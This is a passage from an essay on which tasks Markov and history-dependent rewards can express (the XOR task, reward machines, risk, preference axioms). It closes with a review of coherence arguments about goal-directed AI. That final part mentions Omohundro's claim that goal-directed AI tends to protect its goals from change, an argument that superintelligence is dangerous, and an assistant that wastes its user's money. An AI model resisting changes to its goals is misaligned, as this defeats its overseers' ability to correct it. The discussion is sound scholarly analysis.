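A proof in the same paper contains a more general test for the range criterion. It must be possible to get from any good policy to any other by changing the action in one state at a time, without passing through a bad policy. If a good policy is not optimal from every state, some change in a single state raises its value somewhere and lowers it nowhere, so the new policy must also be good. Repeating this leads to a policy that is optimal from every state. Any mix of the actions of two such policies is also optimal from every state, so one can get from one to the other by changing one state at a time. The XOR task fails the test because 12 and 21 differ in both rooms, and the only policies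 between them are 11 and 22, which are bad. In the two rooms, the range criterion allows 13 of the 15 sets, all except {12, 21} and {11, 22}.

Some tasks remain inexpressible even if Alice may choose the transition probabilities along with the reward, or the discount factor along with the reward (Proposition 4.2). The XOR task is again the example. It remains inexpressible because the test applies whatever the transition probabilities and discount factor are.

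Abel and colleagues add that such examples "likely exist" whenever there is more than one state and more than one action. The test shows that they always do. Suppose the only acceptable policies are two that differ in two states. Changing one into the other, one state's action at a time, must pass through a third policy, which is bad.

Abel and Ho omit the condition "more than one of each" from their informal restatement, published in September 2026. In their version, for *any* finite environment there is a set of acceptable policies that no Markov reward expresses. This is false for an environment with a single state, such as a machine with three buttons that always returns to the same state. Its deterministic stationary policies are "always press A", "always press B" and "always press C". Alice can give a reward of 1 for each button she finds acceptable and 0 for the others. With γ = 1/2,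 the acceptable policies are worth 2 and the others 0, so all seven non-empty sets are expressible. The claim also fails for an environment with only one action, because it has only one policy.

Abel and Ho's version is true for environments with at least two states and two actions. It would be a more serious mistake to change the quantifier over tasks and conclude that Markov rewards can express no task, or hardly any useful ones. Neither version of the theorem implies that.

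### How common inexpressible tasks are

Abel and colleagues estimated how often a randomly chosen set of acceptable policies is expressible. For each data point, they drew 200 random sets and ran an algorithm that finds a suitable reward or shows that none exists. The environments had four states, three actions, random transition probabilities and a discount factor of 0.95, and each set contained two policies, except when they were varying one of these settings.

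In nearly all settings, some sets were inexpressible. The share of expressible sets fell as the sets got larger and as the policies within a set became less alike. Abel and colleagues call the second trend perhaps the most striking. More sets were expressible under the range criterion than under the strict one. They also warn that the trends may depend on the environments chosen.

The test from the previous subsection explains the effect of unlike policies. Two policies can form an expressible set only if they differ in exactly one state. With four states and three actions, there are 3⁴ = 81 deterministic policies. Each differs from 8 of the other 80 in exactly one state, so at most a tenth of all pairs are expressible. The test also implies that the two criteria can give different results only for sets of three or more policies, because whenever a pair meets the range criterion, some other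 reward makes both policies optimal.

These figures are for tasks drawn at random. People don't choose tasks that way, and the policies they find acceptable probably resemble one another more than random ones do. The experiment therefore shows that the XOR task isn't an isolated exception, but it doesn't measure how often designers will want a task that Markov reward can't express.

### The exact conditions for a Markov reward

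Theorem 4.1 leaves open which tasks are expressible. Bowling and colleagues give exact conditions, but for a different kind of task. They start from preferences between prospects, which are probability distributions over finite histories. They define these preferences without reference to any environment, so the preferences also cover histories that can't occur in a given environment.

Four of the conditions are the axioms that John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern used in their theory of expected utility:

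- Completeness: of any two prospects, one is at least as good as the other. Indifference is allowed, but having no view is not.
- Transitivity: if A is at least as good as B, and B is at least as good as C, then A is at least as good as C.
- Independence: someone who prefers A to B also prefers "A if a coin lands heads, C if tails" to "B if heads, C if tails", whatever C is and however biased the coin.
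- Continuity: if B lies between A and C in the ranking, then some gamble between A and C is exactly as good as B.

Preferences satisfy these four axioms exactly when there is a utility function u on histories whose expected value ranks the prospects correctly. That already gives a history-dependent reward, by the recipe in the first section. For a Markov reward, Bowling and colleagues add a fifth axiom, *temporal γ-indifference*. In terms of utility, putting the same step t in front of two prospects multiplies the difference between them by a factor γ(t), which lies between 0 and 1 and depends only on that step:

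u(t·A) − u(t·B) = γ(t) × (u(A) − u(B))

Here t·A means step t followed by A. The axiom itself mentions only preferences, not utilities. If γ(t) = 1/2, for example, it requires indifference between these two gambles:

- a 2/3 chance of t·A and a 1/3 chance of B
- a 2/3 chance of t·B and a 1/3 chance of A

They prove that preferences satisfy all five axioms if and only if there are a Markov reward r and a discount function γ such that expected utility represents the preferences, the empty history has utility 0, and

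u(t·h) = r(t) + γ(t)u(h)

This is the usual recursion for a discounted return, except that the discount may vary from step to step. *Optimizing Return Distributions with Distributional Dynamic Programming* (2025) adapts the fifth axiom to a fixed discount factor.

The XOR task breaks the fifth axiom. After action 1 on the left, Alice prefers action 2 on the right to action 1. The axiom then implies that she prefers action 2 on the right when nothing comes before it, because multiplying a difference by γ(t) can't reverse its sign. But after action 2 on the left, she prefers action 1 on the right, so the axiom also implies the opposite preference. The same contradiction arises for someone who wants a different dinner from last night's. A preference can also break the axiom without reversing. If reaching the final of a tournament doubles the importance of everything afterwards, the factor would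 have to be 2, and the axiom allows no factor above 1.

Other familiar objectives break the earlier axioms. Suppose an agent must produce as much as possible while keeping its expected safety score at 0 or above. Following an example from Bowling and colleagues, compare three prospects:

| Prospect | Expected output | Expected safety score |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1/2 | 0 |
| B | 1 | −1 |
| C | 0 | 1 |

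A is better than B because B violates the constraint. If we mix each of them half and half with C, the mixture with A has an expected output of 1/4. The mixture with B has an expected output of 1/2 and a safety score of exactly 0, so it is allowed and better. The preference has reversed, which violates independence.

Because the axioms apply to all histories, a Markov reward can still express a preference that violates them in a particular environment. For example, if the agent can take only action 1 on the left, the XOR task reduces to taking action 2 on the right, which a Markov reward can express.

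### Several objectives

Skalse and Abate study three classes of task that people might want to set. They define a task as a ranking of all stationary policies, including stochastic ones. They do this because training in a complex environment rarely finds the best policy, so the reward also has to rank imperfect policies correctly.

Their first class consists of tasks with several reward functions and a rule for combining them. They prove that a single Markov reward can reproduce the resulting ranking only if the rule amounts to a weighted sum of the separate values. They compare this result to a theorem of the economist John Harsanyi, in which a weighted sum of individual utilities follows from conditions on how a group's preferences relate to those of its members.

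The two rooms show what this excludes. Suppose that Ann gets 1 whenever the agent takes action 1, that Ben gets 1 whenever it takes action 2, and that the rule is to make the worse-off person as well off as possible:

| Policy | Ann's value | Ben's value | Lower of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| 12 | 4/3 | 2/3 | 2/3 |
| 21 | 2/3 | 4/3 | 2/3 |
| 22 | 0 | 2 | 0 |

The rule ranks 12 and 21 joint first and 11 and 22 joint last, which is the XOR task again. No Markov reward can produce this ranking, whatever weights it gives to Ann and Ben. The rule also ranks tossing a fair coin in each room above all four deterministic policies, since coin-tossing gives Ann and Ben an expected 1 each. This can't happen under a Markov reward, as the previous section showed.

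Skalse and Abate also show that Markov rewards can't in general express strict priorities, where the agent considers a second objective only to break ties on the first. This result depends on including stochastic policies. Suppose the first objective gives 1 for action 1 on the left, and the second gives 1 for action 1 on the right. Strict priority ranks the deterministic policies 11, 12, 21, 22, and adding the two rewards gives the same order, with values of 2, 4/3, 2/3 and 0. More generally, in any one finite environment, a large enough weight on the first objective ranks the deterministic policies correctly, because there are only finitely many of them.

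Suppose we also rank a policy that takes action 1 on the left with probability 0.9 and always takes action 1 on the right. Under strict priority it ranks below policy 12, because it does slightly worse on the first objective. But its rewards sum to 1.87, against 1.33 for policy 12. Giving the first objective a weight of more than 5 puts the two in the right order. If the probability is 0.999 instead of 0.9, the weight must be more than 500, and no finite weight is enough for every such policy. Strict priorities are therefore expressible in a given environment if we rank only deterministic policies, as Abel and colleagues do, but not if we also rank stochastic ones.

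Strict priorities break the continuity axiom, and Shakerinava, Ravanbakhsh and Oberman (2025) drop it in *Beyond Scalar Rewards*. They keep completeness, transitivity and independence, and add the condition that past events don't affect preferences about the future. They prove that such preferences can always be represented by a reward that is a list of numbers, compared in order of priority. Their main example is an axiom called Safety First, under which any chance of a catastrophe, however small, is worse than any prospect without one. Two numbers per step are then enough, one for safety and one for everything else. The optimal policies also keep many of the convenient properties they have with ordinary rewards, which isn't true when the designer instead sets a constraint such as the minimum safety score above.

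### Risk

Someone may prefer a certain return of 5 to an even chance of 11 or nothing, even though the gamble's expected return is 5.5. Economists usually model such caution by applying a function that rises ever more slowly, such as a logarithm, to the payoff. One might hope to do the same in reinforcement learning by redesigning the reward.

Skalse and Abate prove that if γ is at least 1/2 and two Markov rewards rank all conceivable trajectories in the same way, then the return under one is a positive multiple of the return under the other, plus a constant. So no Markov reward has a return equal to the logarithm of another reward's return, except in trivial cases. Intuitively, whether a gamble is worth taking for a cautious agent may depend on how much the agent has already gained, which a Markov reward can't take into account.

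Bowling and colleagues describe a case in which avoiding risk requires memory. An agent receives a first reward of 0 or 1 at random, then chooses a second reward of 0 or 1. Suppose the two first rewards are equally likely, there is no discounting, and the aim is to maximize the mean total reward minus c times its variance. Always choosing 1 gives a mean of 1.5 and a variance of 0.25. Choosing the opposite of the first reward always gives a total of 1, with no variance, which is better when c is greater than 2. An agent can follow that policy only if it remembers the first reward. Bowling and colleagues trace the problem to the fifth axiom and note that enlarging the state can solve it.

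Skalse and Abate's theorem covers all possible trajectories, including ones that cannot occur in a given environment. In a tree-shaped environment, where the agent can reach each state by only one route, each state identifies the path that led to it, and a second reward can transform the returns in any way. Skalse and Abate reply that designing such a reward would require detailed knowledge of the environment, and that the reward would not produce the same behaviour in other environments.

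### What the agent could do

Skalse and Abate call their third class of tasks *modal*. These tasks concern what is possible as well as what happens. An example is "always be able to return to the start". The agent need not return, but it must never enter a state from which it can't.

For any modal task in any one environment, some ordinary Markov reward ranks policies the same way the task does. In a house where the cellar door locks behind the agent, the reward can penalize entering the cellar, but that penalty would be a mistake in a house where the door stays open. Skalse and Abate prove that no single Markov reward works in all environments if the task really depends on what is possible.

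This limitation is weaker than the one in Theorem 4.1. The XOR task has no Markov reward, even for a designer who knows the two rooms perfectly. A modal task does have a Markov reward in every environment, but the reward has to change with the environment. Skalse and Abate consider this a serious limitation in practice, because the designer would have to work out by hand which states allow a return, and reinforcement learning is meant for environments that nobody has fully described.

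### Changing more than the reward

*Recursive Reward Aggregation* (Tang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) keeps the reward Markov but replaces the discounted sum with other summaries that an agent can compute one step at a time, such as the largest reward, the smallest reward, or the ratio of average reward to its variability. This extends what a Markov reward can express. Suppose the agent visits each of the two rooms once and only its largest reward counts. A reward of 1 for action 1 in either room then gives 11, 12 and 21 a score of 1 and 22 a score of 0. This is the set that no discounted sum could express under the strict criterion. The XOR task still cannot be expressed this way, because one acceptable and one unacceptable policy both take whichever action earns the largest reward overall, so both get the top score.

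Other papers revise the axioms. *Rationalizing Boltzmann Rationality* (2026) applies the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms only to chance events in the environment, not to the agent's own random choices. This allows for agents that value some randomness in their behaviour, much as the penalty in the previous section made stochastic policies uniquely optimal. *History-Dependent Recursive Preferences in Markov Decision Processes* (2026) lets preferences depend on the full history. It still requires preferences to be consistent over time, meaning that the decision-maker always agrees with their future self about what to do next, and uses the result as a basis for replacing the full history with a smaller state.

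No known alternative is better than Markov reward in every respect. *On The Expressivity of Objective-Specification Formalisms in Reinforcement Learning* (Subramani, Williams and colleagues, 2023) compares 17 ways of specifying an objective by the rankings of stationary policies that each can produce. Two of them, reward machines (which give the reward a small memory) and linear temporal logic (which states conditions on how events unfold over time), can each express tasks that the other can't. A few very general methods can express everything that the methods below them can, but Subramani and colleagues suspect that none of these general methods is practical to optimize in general.

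## Why the two results are compatible

The two results are compatible because the indicator reward singles out one deterministic stationary policy at a time, while the 2021 theorem concerns sets of policies. According to the theorem, some sets have no Markov reward that makes every policy in the set optimal and every other policy worse.

Skalse and Abate accept both results in the same paper. They note that a Markov reward can always express a task if the task is a single desired policy that is stationary and deterministic. They call this version of the problem "rather trivial" and define tasks as rankings instead.

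### Counting in the two rooms

The two-room environment is small enough to count every task of each kind. With γ = 1/2, let

a = 4/3 × (R(left, 1) − R(left, 2))

b = 2/3 × (R(right, 1) − R(right, 2))

Here a is what a policy gains by taking action 1 instead of action 2 on every visit to the left room, and b is the corresponding gain for the right room. If we subtract V(22) from every value, policy 22 has value 0, 12 has value a, 21 has value b, and 11 has value a + b. A Markov reward's ranking of the four policies therefore depends only on a and b. If neither is zero, there are four combinations of signs, and each makes a different policy uniquely optimal. The other counts for Markov reward in the table below come from the previous section.

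A history-dependent reward can give each of the four action pairs any value we choose, independently of the others. Suppose the reward is zero except on the second step, when it is u(i, j) for action i on the left followed by action j on the right. Then V(ij) = u(i, j)/2. To express the XOR task, for example, we can set u(i, j) to 1 if the two actions differ and 0 if they match. A state-only reward gives all four pairs the same value, because the agent visits both rooms equally often whatever it does.

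| Task | Number of tasks | State-only reward | Markov reward | History-dependent reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Make one policy uniquely optimal | 4 | 0 | 4 | 4 |
| Set of acceptable policies, strict criterion | 15 | 1 | 9 | 15 |
| Set of acceptable policies, range criterion | 15 | 1 | 13 | 15 |
| Ranking of all four policies, no ties | 24 | 0 | 8 | 24 |

The two results are compatible partly because the first uses rewards that look back and the second forbids them. The kind of task also matters. In the Markov column of the table, the environment and the type of reward stay the same, but the share of expressible tasks falls from all of them to a third when the kind of task changes.

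The difference is far greater in larger environments. Suppose there are n states and k actions, and that every policy visits every state. A Markov reward can make any of the kⁿ deterministic stationary policies uniquely optimal. Under the strict criterion, a reward can permit any non-empty set of actions in each state, so the number of expressible sets of policies is (2ᵏ − 1)ⁿ. With four states and three actions, a Markov reward can express each of the 81 policies individually, but only 2,401 of the roughly 2.4 × 10²⁴ sets of policies.

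### What a claim about expressivity has to fix

A claim such as "reward can express any task" is neither true nor false until it settles at least five things:

- **The kind of task.** It may be one policy, a set of policies or a ranking. For a ranking, it also matters which policies are in it.
- **The standard of success.** A constant reward makes every policy optimal and no policy uniquely optimal. The set {11, 12, 21} meets the range criterion but not the strict one.
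- **What the reward may depend on.** It may be the state, the state and action, or the whole history.
- **One environment or many.** A reward that expresses a task in one environment may fail in another.
- **What the agent maximizes.** With a penalty for departing from a reference policy, a stochastic policy can be uniquely optimal. With expected return alone, it cannot.

The choice of policies to rank can matter even when all of them are stochastic. Suppose one agent tosses a fair coin once, at the start, and then follows 12 or 21 forever. Another agent tosses a new coin on every visit to either room. Both take each action in each room equally often on average, so every Markov reward gives them the same value. But if a history-dependent reward gives 1 whenever the action on the right differs from the one just taken on the left, the first agent gets 2/3 and the second gets 1/3. This affects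 Subramani and colleagues' comparison of 17 ways of specifying objectives, which ranks only stationary policies. They point out that one of the most expressive methods, which ranks policies by how often they take each action in each state, could no longer express everything that reward machines can if the ranking included policies with memory.

Abel and colleagues prove that a task can be expressible in each of several environments without any single reward expressing it in all of them. For example, suppose that Alice ranks policies by the number of rooms in which they take action 1. Policy 11 comes first, 12 and 21 tie, and 22 comes last. If the agent starts in the left room, the tie requires action 1 to be worth twice as much on the right as on the left, for example 2 and 1, with 0 for action 2. If the agent starts in the right room, the weights 4/3 and 2/3 swap, and action 1 must be worth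 twice as much on the left. The only rewards that meet both conditions give the two actions equal rewards in each room, so all four policies tie. Abel and colleagues conclude that Alice may need to know exactly which environment Bob will be in. She doesn't need to know this for a single policy, because the indicator reward doesn't depend on the start state or the transition probabilities, and it makes that policy optimal in every endless environment with the same states and actions.

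Comparing reward with other ways of specifying goals requires the same care. Neither Markov reward nor linear temporal logic, for example, is simply more expressive than the other. A formula in linear temporal logic specifies a condition that each trajectory either meets or fails, and a policy's score is the probability of meeting it. In the two rooms, each deterministic policy produces one trajectory, so its score is 0 or 1. Temporal logic can therefore express all 15 sets of acceptable policies, while Markov reward can express 9 under the strict criterion. But temporal logic can express none of the 24 rankings without ties, while Markov reward can express 8. Of the 75 rankings possible when ties are allowed, Markov reward can express 17 and temporal logic 15, and they have only 5 in common.

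Average reward, the long-run average per step, can express some rankings that Markov reward can't, but the reverse is also true. Abel and Ho mark average reward as more expressive in a table comparing eleven goal languages, but it isn't by the definition that Subramani and colleagues use. They call one method at least as expressive as another only if it can produce every ranking that the other can, in every environment. Suppose an agent starts in a lobby with two doors that both lead to the left room, and then alternates between the left and right rooms forever. A discounted Markov reward can rank the first door higher by giving a reward of 1 for using it. Anything that happens only once has no effect on the long-run average, so average reward can't rank either door above the other.

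### The Markov condition depends on the state

Whether a reward is Markov depends on how the state is defined. *Reinforcement Learning with Symbolic Reward Machines* gives the example of an agent that has to collect wood before it can fill a machine with it. We can set this example in the two rooms. The left room is a woodshed, where action 1 picks up wood, and the right room is a workshop, where action 1 loads the machine. Action 2 does nothing in either room. The agent earns a reward of 1 only the first time it loads the machine after picking up wood.

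With γ = 1/2, policy 11 has value 1/2 and the other three have value 0. No Markov reward can produce this ranking if the state is just the room. For 12, 21 and 22 to tie, a and b must both be 0, and then 11 ties with them too. A Markov reward can still make 11 uniquely optimal, for example by giving a reward of 1 for action 1 in either room. But any reward that does this makes a and b both positive, so an agent that picks up wood and never delivers it does better than one that does nothing.

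A reward machine solves this by adding memory. It is a device with finitely many memory states, and at each step it updates its memory and pays a reward according to what has just happened. This errand needs three memory states:

| Memory | What the agent does | New memory | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| No wood | Action 1 in the left room | Wood | 0 |
| Wood | Action 1 in the right room | Done | 1 |
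| Any | Anything else | Unchanged | 0 |

Now let the state be the room together with the memory, which gives 2 × 3 = 6 states. The reward is 1 for action 1 in the state (right, wood) and 0 everywhere else, which is a Markov reward. The errand is the same as before, with a different description of the state.

The symbolic-machines paper uses the same construction to prove that its learning method finds an optimal policy under the conditions that guarantee this for Q-learning, a standard algorithm for Markov rewards. Corazza, Gavran and Neider (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Stochastic Reward Machines*, likewise say that a reward machine is meant to keep just enough memory to make the reward Markov again. In their example, a miner must find equipment, then gold or platinum, and then reach a market, where the reward is 1 for gold and 1.1 for platinum. Five memory states are enough: starting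 out, equipped, carrying gold, carrying platinum and finished.

The agent must be able to see the memory. *Expressive Reward Synthesis with the Runtime Monitoring Language* (Donnelly, Ferrando and Belardinelli, 2025) discusses an earlier system that kept it hidden. In the errand, the reward would seem random to an agent that saw only the room, because loading the machine would sometimes give a reward of 1 and sometimes 0. A learning method can also use such contradictions to work out what memory is missing. The method in the symbolic-machines paper starts with a machine with a single memory state. Whenever an observed reward differs from the machine's prediction, the method looks for a new machine that fits every run that has produced a contradiction so far.

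The XOR task needs even less memory than the errand. Three states are enough: the left state, the right state after action 1, and the right state after action 2. In either right state, the agent gets a reward of 1 for taking the action it did not take in the left state. Alice can make the task expressible by adding one state, but, as the previous section explained, she can't do so by changing the transition probabilities or the discount factor.

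Enlarging the state is consistent with the 2021 theorem because it creates a new environment, and the theorem applies there too. The errand's six states allow 2⁶ = 64 deterministic stationary policies instead of 4, and some sets of these policies still can't be expressed by any Markov reward. For example, if Alice accepts only two policies and they differ in two states, no Markov reward expresses the task, for the reason given in the previous section. Adding memory makes particular tasks expressible, but with a finite number of states it never makes every set of policies expressible.

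If the state is the whole history, every history-dependent reward is Markov, so the Markov condition excludes nothing. But this doesn't show what a Markov reward can express over the states an agent actually has.

### What the memory costs

With a reward machine, the number of states is at most the number of environment states times the number of memory states. The second factor depends heavily on what the machine has to record. Ten errands in a fixed order need 11 memory states, one for each number of errands completed, from 0 to 10. If the agent may do them in any order, the machine must record which ones are done, which takes 2¹⁰ = 1,024 memory states. Keeping the whole history takes far more states. In the two rooms there are 2ᵗ possible histories after t steps, so an agent that acts for 20 steps needs 2,097,151 states, counting the histories of every length up to 20. The agent also never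 returns to a state within a run, so it can't use what it learned on one visit to do better on the next.

Some tasks need infinitely many memory states. Suppose the agent may pick up any number of logs and must then load exactly that many. A machine with m memory states must be in the same state for at least two of the m + 1 counts from 0 to m, so it will treat those counts as the same from then on. Ordinary reward machines can recognize only regular languages, which exclude patterns that require unlimited counting. Donnelly and colleagues allow the machine to store variables, such as a counter, which keeps the description of the task short but may make the number of possible states infinite.

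These drawbacks help explain why Abel and colleagues hold the environment fixed. They anticipate the objection that some tasks are inexpressible only because they restrict rewards to be Markov. They reply that history-dependent rewards are worth studying but raise the question of whether the state space must change too. They also note that economists, biologists and others commonly use "reward" to mean the immediate worth of a situation, such as the cost of buying a solar panel, and a Markov reward fits this use. Alice may also know much more about the environment than Bob can perceive or represent.

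The last reason seems to me the most important for practice, but it does not settle which question to ask.

 

The 2021 theorem matters to a designer whose agent has fixed sensors and memory, because it shows that sometimes no reward on the agent's states can convey the task. A designer who can add memory needs to know how much the task requires.

### What history-dependent reward cannot express

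History-dependent reward expresses every task in the table, but this is partly because the two rooms involve no chance. Each of the four policies produces its own trajectory, so a reward can give each one any value. In general, the value of a policy is an average over trajectories:

V(π) = Σ P(h | π) G(h), summed over all trajectories h

A history-dependent reward allows a lot of freedom in choosing the returns G(h), but V is still linear in the probabilities.

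Suppose that a coin toss sends the agent into one of the two rooms, where it acts once before the episode ends. The policy that takes action i on the left and action j on the right now has the value

V(ij) = 1/2 × G(left, i) + 1/2 × G(right, j)

So V(12) + V(21) = V(11) + V(22) for every reward, including history-dependent ones. The XOR task is inexpressible again, and the counts for history-dependent reward drop to 9, 13 and 8. Letting the reward depend on history doesn't help, because the task is to take different actions in the two rooms and each run visits only one room.

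Because of the same linearity, no reward can rank a coin toss between two policies above both of them. History-dependent reward therefore can't express the previous section's rule of making the worse-off of Ann and Ben as well off as possible. That rule ranks a single toss between 11 and 22 above either policy, because the toss gives each person an expected 1.

An agent that maximizes the expected square root of its return would choose the certain 5 in the previous section's example, because the expected square root is about 2.24 for the certain 5 and 1.66 for the gamble. No Markov reward can reproduce such a utility function in general, but a history-dependent reward can, by giving the agent the increase in the square root of its return so far at each step. Without discounting, original rewards of 4 and then 5 take the total from 0 to 4 to 9, so the new rewards are 2 and then 1. With discounting,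 the new reward at step t must also be divided by γᵗ.

A penalty on variance is different because it can produce a ranking that no history-dependent reward can match. Under the sample reward from the first section, policies 11 and 12 have certain returns of 8 and 10. A coin toss between them has a mean of 9 and a variance of 1. If the score is the mean minus twice the variance, the toss scores 7, which is lower than either policy. Under any history-dependent reward, the toss's value must lie between those of the two policies, so it cannot rank below both. In the example from Bowling and colleagues, where enlarging the state helps, the reward only has to make one cautious policy optimal, not rank every policy by mean and variance.

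The difference is whether the nonlinear function applies to each trajectory before averaging, like the square root, or to averages over trajectories, like the variance penalty. Subramani and colleagues prove that if we may apply any function to the return of each trajectory, a Markov reward can express any objective that scores trajectories and averages the scores. They choose rewards that give every trajectory a different return. In the two rooms, let γ = 1/10 and give a reward of 1 for action 1 and 2 for action 2. Policy 12 then has a return of 1.212121…, whose digits match its actions in order. Because the digits identify the trajectory, a function of the return can assign it any score. Subramani and colleagues acknowledge that this relies on unlimited precision, which computers don't have.

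They also give an example of an objective that no score for trajectories can express: making some trajectory happen with probability at least 1/2, with no preference for a higher probability. If probabilities of 1/2 and 1 are equally good, then by linearity a probability of 0 is equally good too.

Reward machines also can't express some rankings that temporal logic can. Suppose Alice wants the agent never to take action 2 in the left room, and considers one slip as bad as many, however late it comes. An agent that slips with some fixed probability on each visit will almost certainly slip eventually, even if that probability is one in a million. Alice therefore ranks all such agents equally, below one that never slips. A reward machine can't express this ranking because it has only finitely many different rewards, and discounting makes the value change gradually as the probability of a slip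 approaches zero. A history-dependent reward can express it if penalties may grow without limit. With γ = 1/2, for example, a penalty of 2ᵗ for a first slip at step t always lowers the discounted return by exactly 1.

Subramani and colleagues connect these limits to the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms. Suppose an environment has only finitely many possible trajectories, and preferences between policies depend only on the probabilities of those trajectories. Then any complete and transitive ranking of policies that cannot be expressed by scoring trajectories must violate continuity or independence. They ask whether someone who accepts both axioms would gain much by going beyond such scores. Someone might reject independence in the case of the toss between Ann and Ben, because it requires a toss between two equally good policies to be no better than either. One can avoid the conflict by making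 the toss an event in the environment, so that it appears in the history and can be rewarded. If the toss does not appear in the history, no reward can favour it, however much of the history the reward depends on.

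## What the two results say about goal-directedness

Writers on AI safety have long disagreed about whether theorems of rational choice show that advanced AI will pursue goals. In 2018, Shah claimed in *Coherence arguments do not entail goal-directed behavior* that every behaviour maximizes some utility function. A utility function assigns a number to each possible outcome, and an agent maximizes expected utility if no available option has a higher average utility than the one it takes. When the outcomes are whole histories, maximizing expected utility amounts to maximizing a history-dependent reward.

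### From coherence to danger

Suppose someone prefers tea to coffee, coffee to juice and juice to tea, and will pay a cent to swap any drink for one they like better. Starting with tea, they pay a cent for juice, another for coffee and a third for tea, which leaves them with the drink they started with and three cents less. Their strategy is *dominated*, meaning that some other strategy never does worse and is certain to do better in at least one situation. Losses like this one are the basis of *coherence arguments*, which conclude that a rational agent must maximize expected utility.

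Shah and, later, Grace (2021), in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, both reconstruct an argument that leads from such losses to danger from AI. Their accounts combine into six steps:

1. An agent that can't be described as maximizing expected utility is following a dominated strategy.
2. People won't notice such mistakes in a superintelligent agent, because the agent could notice them too and would correct them.
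3. A superintelligent agent will therefore look to us like a maximizer of expected utility.
4. A maximizer of expected utility is goal-directed, which means that it consistently does whatever makes certain favoured outcomes more likely.
5. A very capable goal-directed agent is dangerous if its goals differ from ours, even slightly.
6. Superintelligent AI is therefore dangerous unless its designers get its goals right.

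Two ideas support the claim about danger. Steve Omohundro argued in *The Basic AI Drives* that AI systems with goals will tend to pursue some of the same things whatever their goals are, such as protection from having their goals changed. The second idea is Goodhart's law, that a measure of what we want becomes a worse guide once something optimizes it hard. Bales examines a version of the whole argument in *Will AI Avoid Exploitation* and notes that Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent writer on AI risk, holds more nuanced views than the argument suggests.

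*There are no coherence theorems* (EJT, 2023) disputes even the first step, arguing that none of the theorems usually cited proves it. The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem, for example, derives expected utility from four axioms, none of which is about dominated strategies, so the coherence argument also has to show that violating each axiom leads to a loss.

It is hard to show that violating the completeness axiom makes an agent worse off. Suppose an agent prefers a violin to the same violin with a scratch, and has no view on how either compares with a cello. It might trade the violin for the cello and then the cello for the scratched violin, which leaves it worse off than if it had kept the violin. But it can avoid this loss by refusing anything worse than an option it has already turned down. It then keeps the cello, still with no view on how the cello compares with the violin. To follow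 this rule, the agent has to remember what it gave up. Defenders of completeness object that past offers shouldn't matter to a rational choice among the options that remain.

### Shah's objection

Shah disputes a later step, from maximizing expected utility to having goals. Whatever an agent does, its behaviour maximizes expected utility under some history-based indicator reward. Some behaviour isn't goal-directed, so maximizing expected utility can't imply being goal-directed.

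Shah leaves "goal-directed" informal and gives examples instead: a robot that constantly twitches, an agent that always chooses the action whose name starts with the letter A, and an agent that follows a table of randomly chosen actions, one for every history. None of them seems to be aiming at anything, yet each maximizes some utility function, and there's no particular way to exploit any of them. In the two-room environment, policy 11 is like the agent that always chooses A, because it takes action 1 wherever it is. It is uniquely optimal under its own indicator reward.

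Once someone has filled in the random table, it is a deterministic policy with memory, and a history-dependent reward can make it the only optimal policy. Expected return can't do this for a truly stochastic policy, such as that of a robot whose motors respond to fresh random numbers. One can still describe such a robot as indifferent between all histories, but then every policy ties for optimal. One can also choose a utility function that ranks the history that occurred above all others, but only after the robot has finished. AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* (2021) uses this second description to explain why any observed history is consistent with coherence. Shah's argument needs only that some utility function fits, so neither limitation affects it.

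The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem is useful even if every behaviour passes the test, because it tells someone who already has preferences and uncertain beliefs how to combine the two. Shah says that most of its axioms are about gambles. In a deterministic world, the only remaining requirement is that preferences be transitive, and an observer who sees an agent produce one history can satisfy it by ranking that history first.

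Restricting utility to depend only on the state of the world at a given moment can give the theorem more content. But the theorem doesn't require this restriction, and people care about many things that no single moment reveals, such as whether a pianist played a whole piece or just the final bars. The restriction also sometimes excludes nothing, since all policies in the two rooms tie under a state-only reward.

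Shah anticipates the objection that a twitching robot isn't intelligent. In principle, the robot could be intelligent, with an accurate model of the world, but not use that model to choose its actions. Shah agrees "wholeheartedly" that nobody would build such a machine. But this is a fact about what people want from machines, so an argument that uses it doesn't rest on the theorem alone.

Shah also argues that a small error in a utility function needn't be dangerous. A utility function could give 1 to acceptable histories and 0 to all others. If its designer mistakenly gives 1 to a history in which someone stubs a toe, the worst result is a stubbed toe. The familiar disaster scenarios come from errors about broad concepts, such as whether people care if their experiences are real, and such errors arise in utility functions that already describe a goal.

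According to Grace, Richard Ngo agrees with Shah's objection and Eric Drexler makes a related argument.

### Agents that already have goals

Some critics accept Shah's reasoning but reply that it misses the purpose of coherence theorems, which they take to be about agents we already assume to be goal-directed. They argue that if an agent cares about outcomes and doesn't want to waste its chances of getting them, expected utility is the right mathematical model for it. This is the reverse of the inference Shah attacks, which starts from expected utility and concludes that the agent has goals.

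This is a good defence of the theorems, but accepting it means giving up the argument from coherence to danger. If the theorems assume goals, they can't also be the reason to expect them. Critics who take this view may still expect goal-directed AI for other reasons. For example, people may want systems that can carry out long, complicated plans, and such planning looks goal-directed almost by definition.

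Coherence is also hard to apply to what an agent does over time. The original theorem concerns preferences at a single moment between gambles with known probabilities, but an observer sees a series of actions and has to decide what the agent was choosing between. Grace describes a traveller who pays to fly to Paris and then pays to fly home. The traveller wasted the money if they care only about where they are, but not if they care about the whole trip and wanted to visit Paris.

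If an observer judges an agent's preferences only by its location, a person who goes on holiday and then returns home looks inconsistent, but if the observer considers whole histories, any behaviour is consistent with some preference. The observer must also allow for the agent's beliefs, and almost any finite series of choices can be consistent if those beliefs are strange enough. Requiring beliefs and preferences to be reasonable would exclude the strange ones, but the theorems don't define "reasonable", so that requirement needs its own justification.

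### Coherence as a pressure

Grace accepts that any behaviour might be coherent, but doesn't think this makes coherence uninformative about behaviour. Shah's argument is about what coherence logically implies, while forecasts about AI depend on what is probable. Coherence could make some kinds of behaviour much more common than others without ruling any out.

Grace mainly argues that coherence depends on what is inside an agent as well as on what it does. In one example, an assistant program buys its user a gym membership at $5 a week, then accepts an upgrade to $7 that adds morning classes. It then accepts a discount of $1 a week for using the gym only in the evenings. The user now pays $6 and can't go to the morning classes, so the original membership would have been better. An observer can explain this by supposing that the program likes agreeing to things. But if the program actually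 contains a preference for saving money and a preference for better memberships, and weighs them differently from one offer to the next, then it is wasting money by its own standards and has a reason to change.

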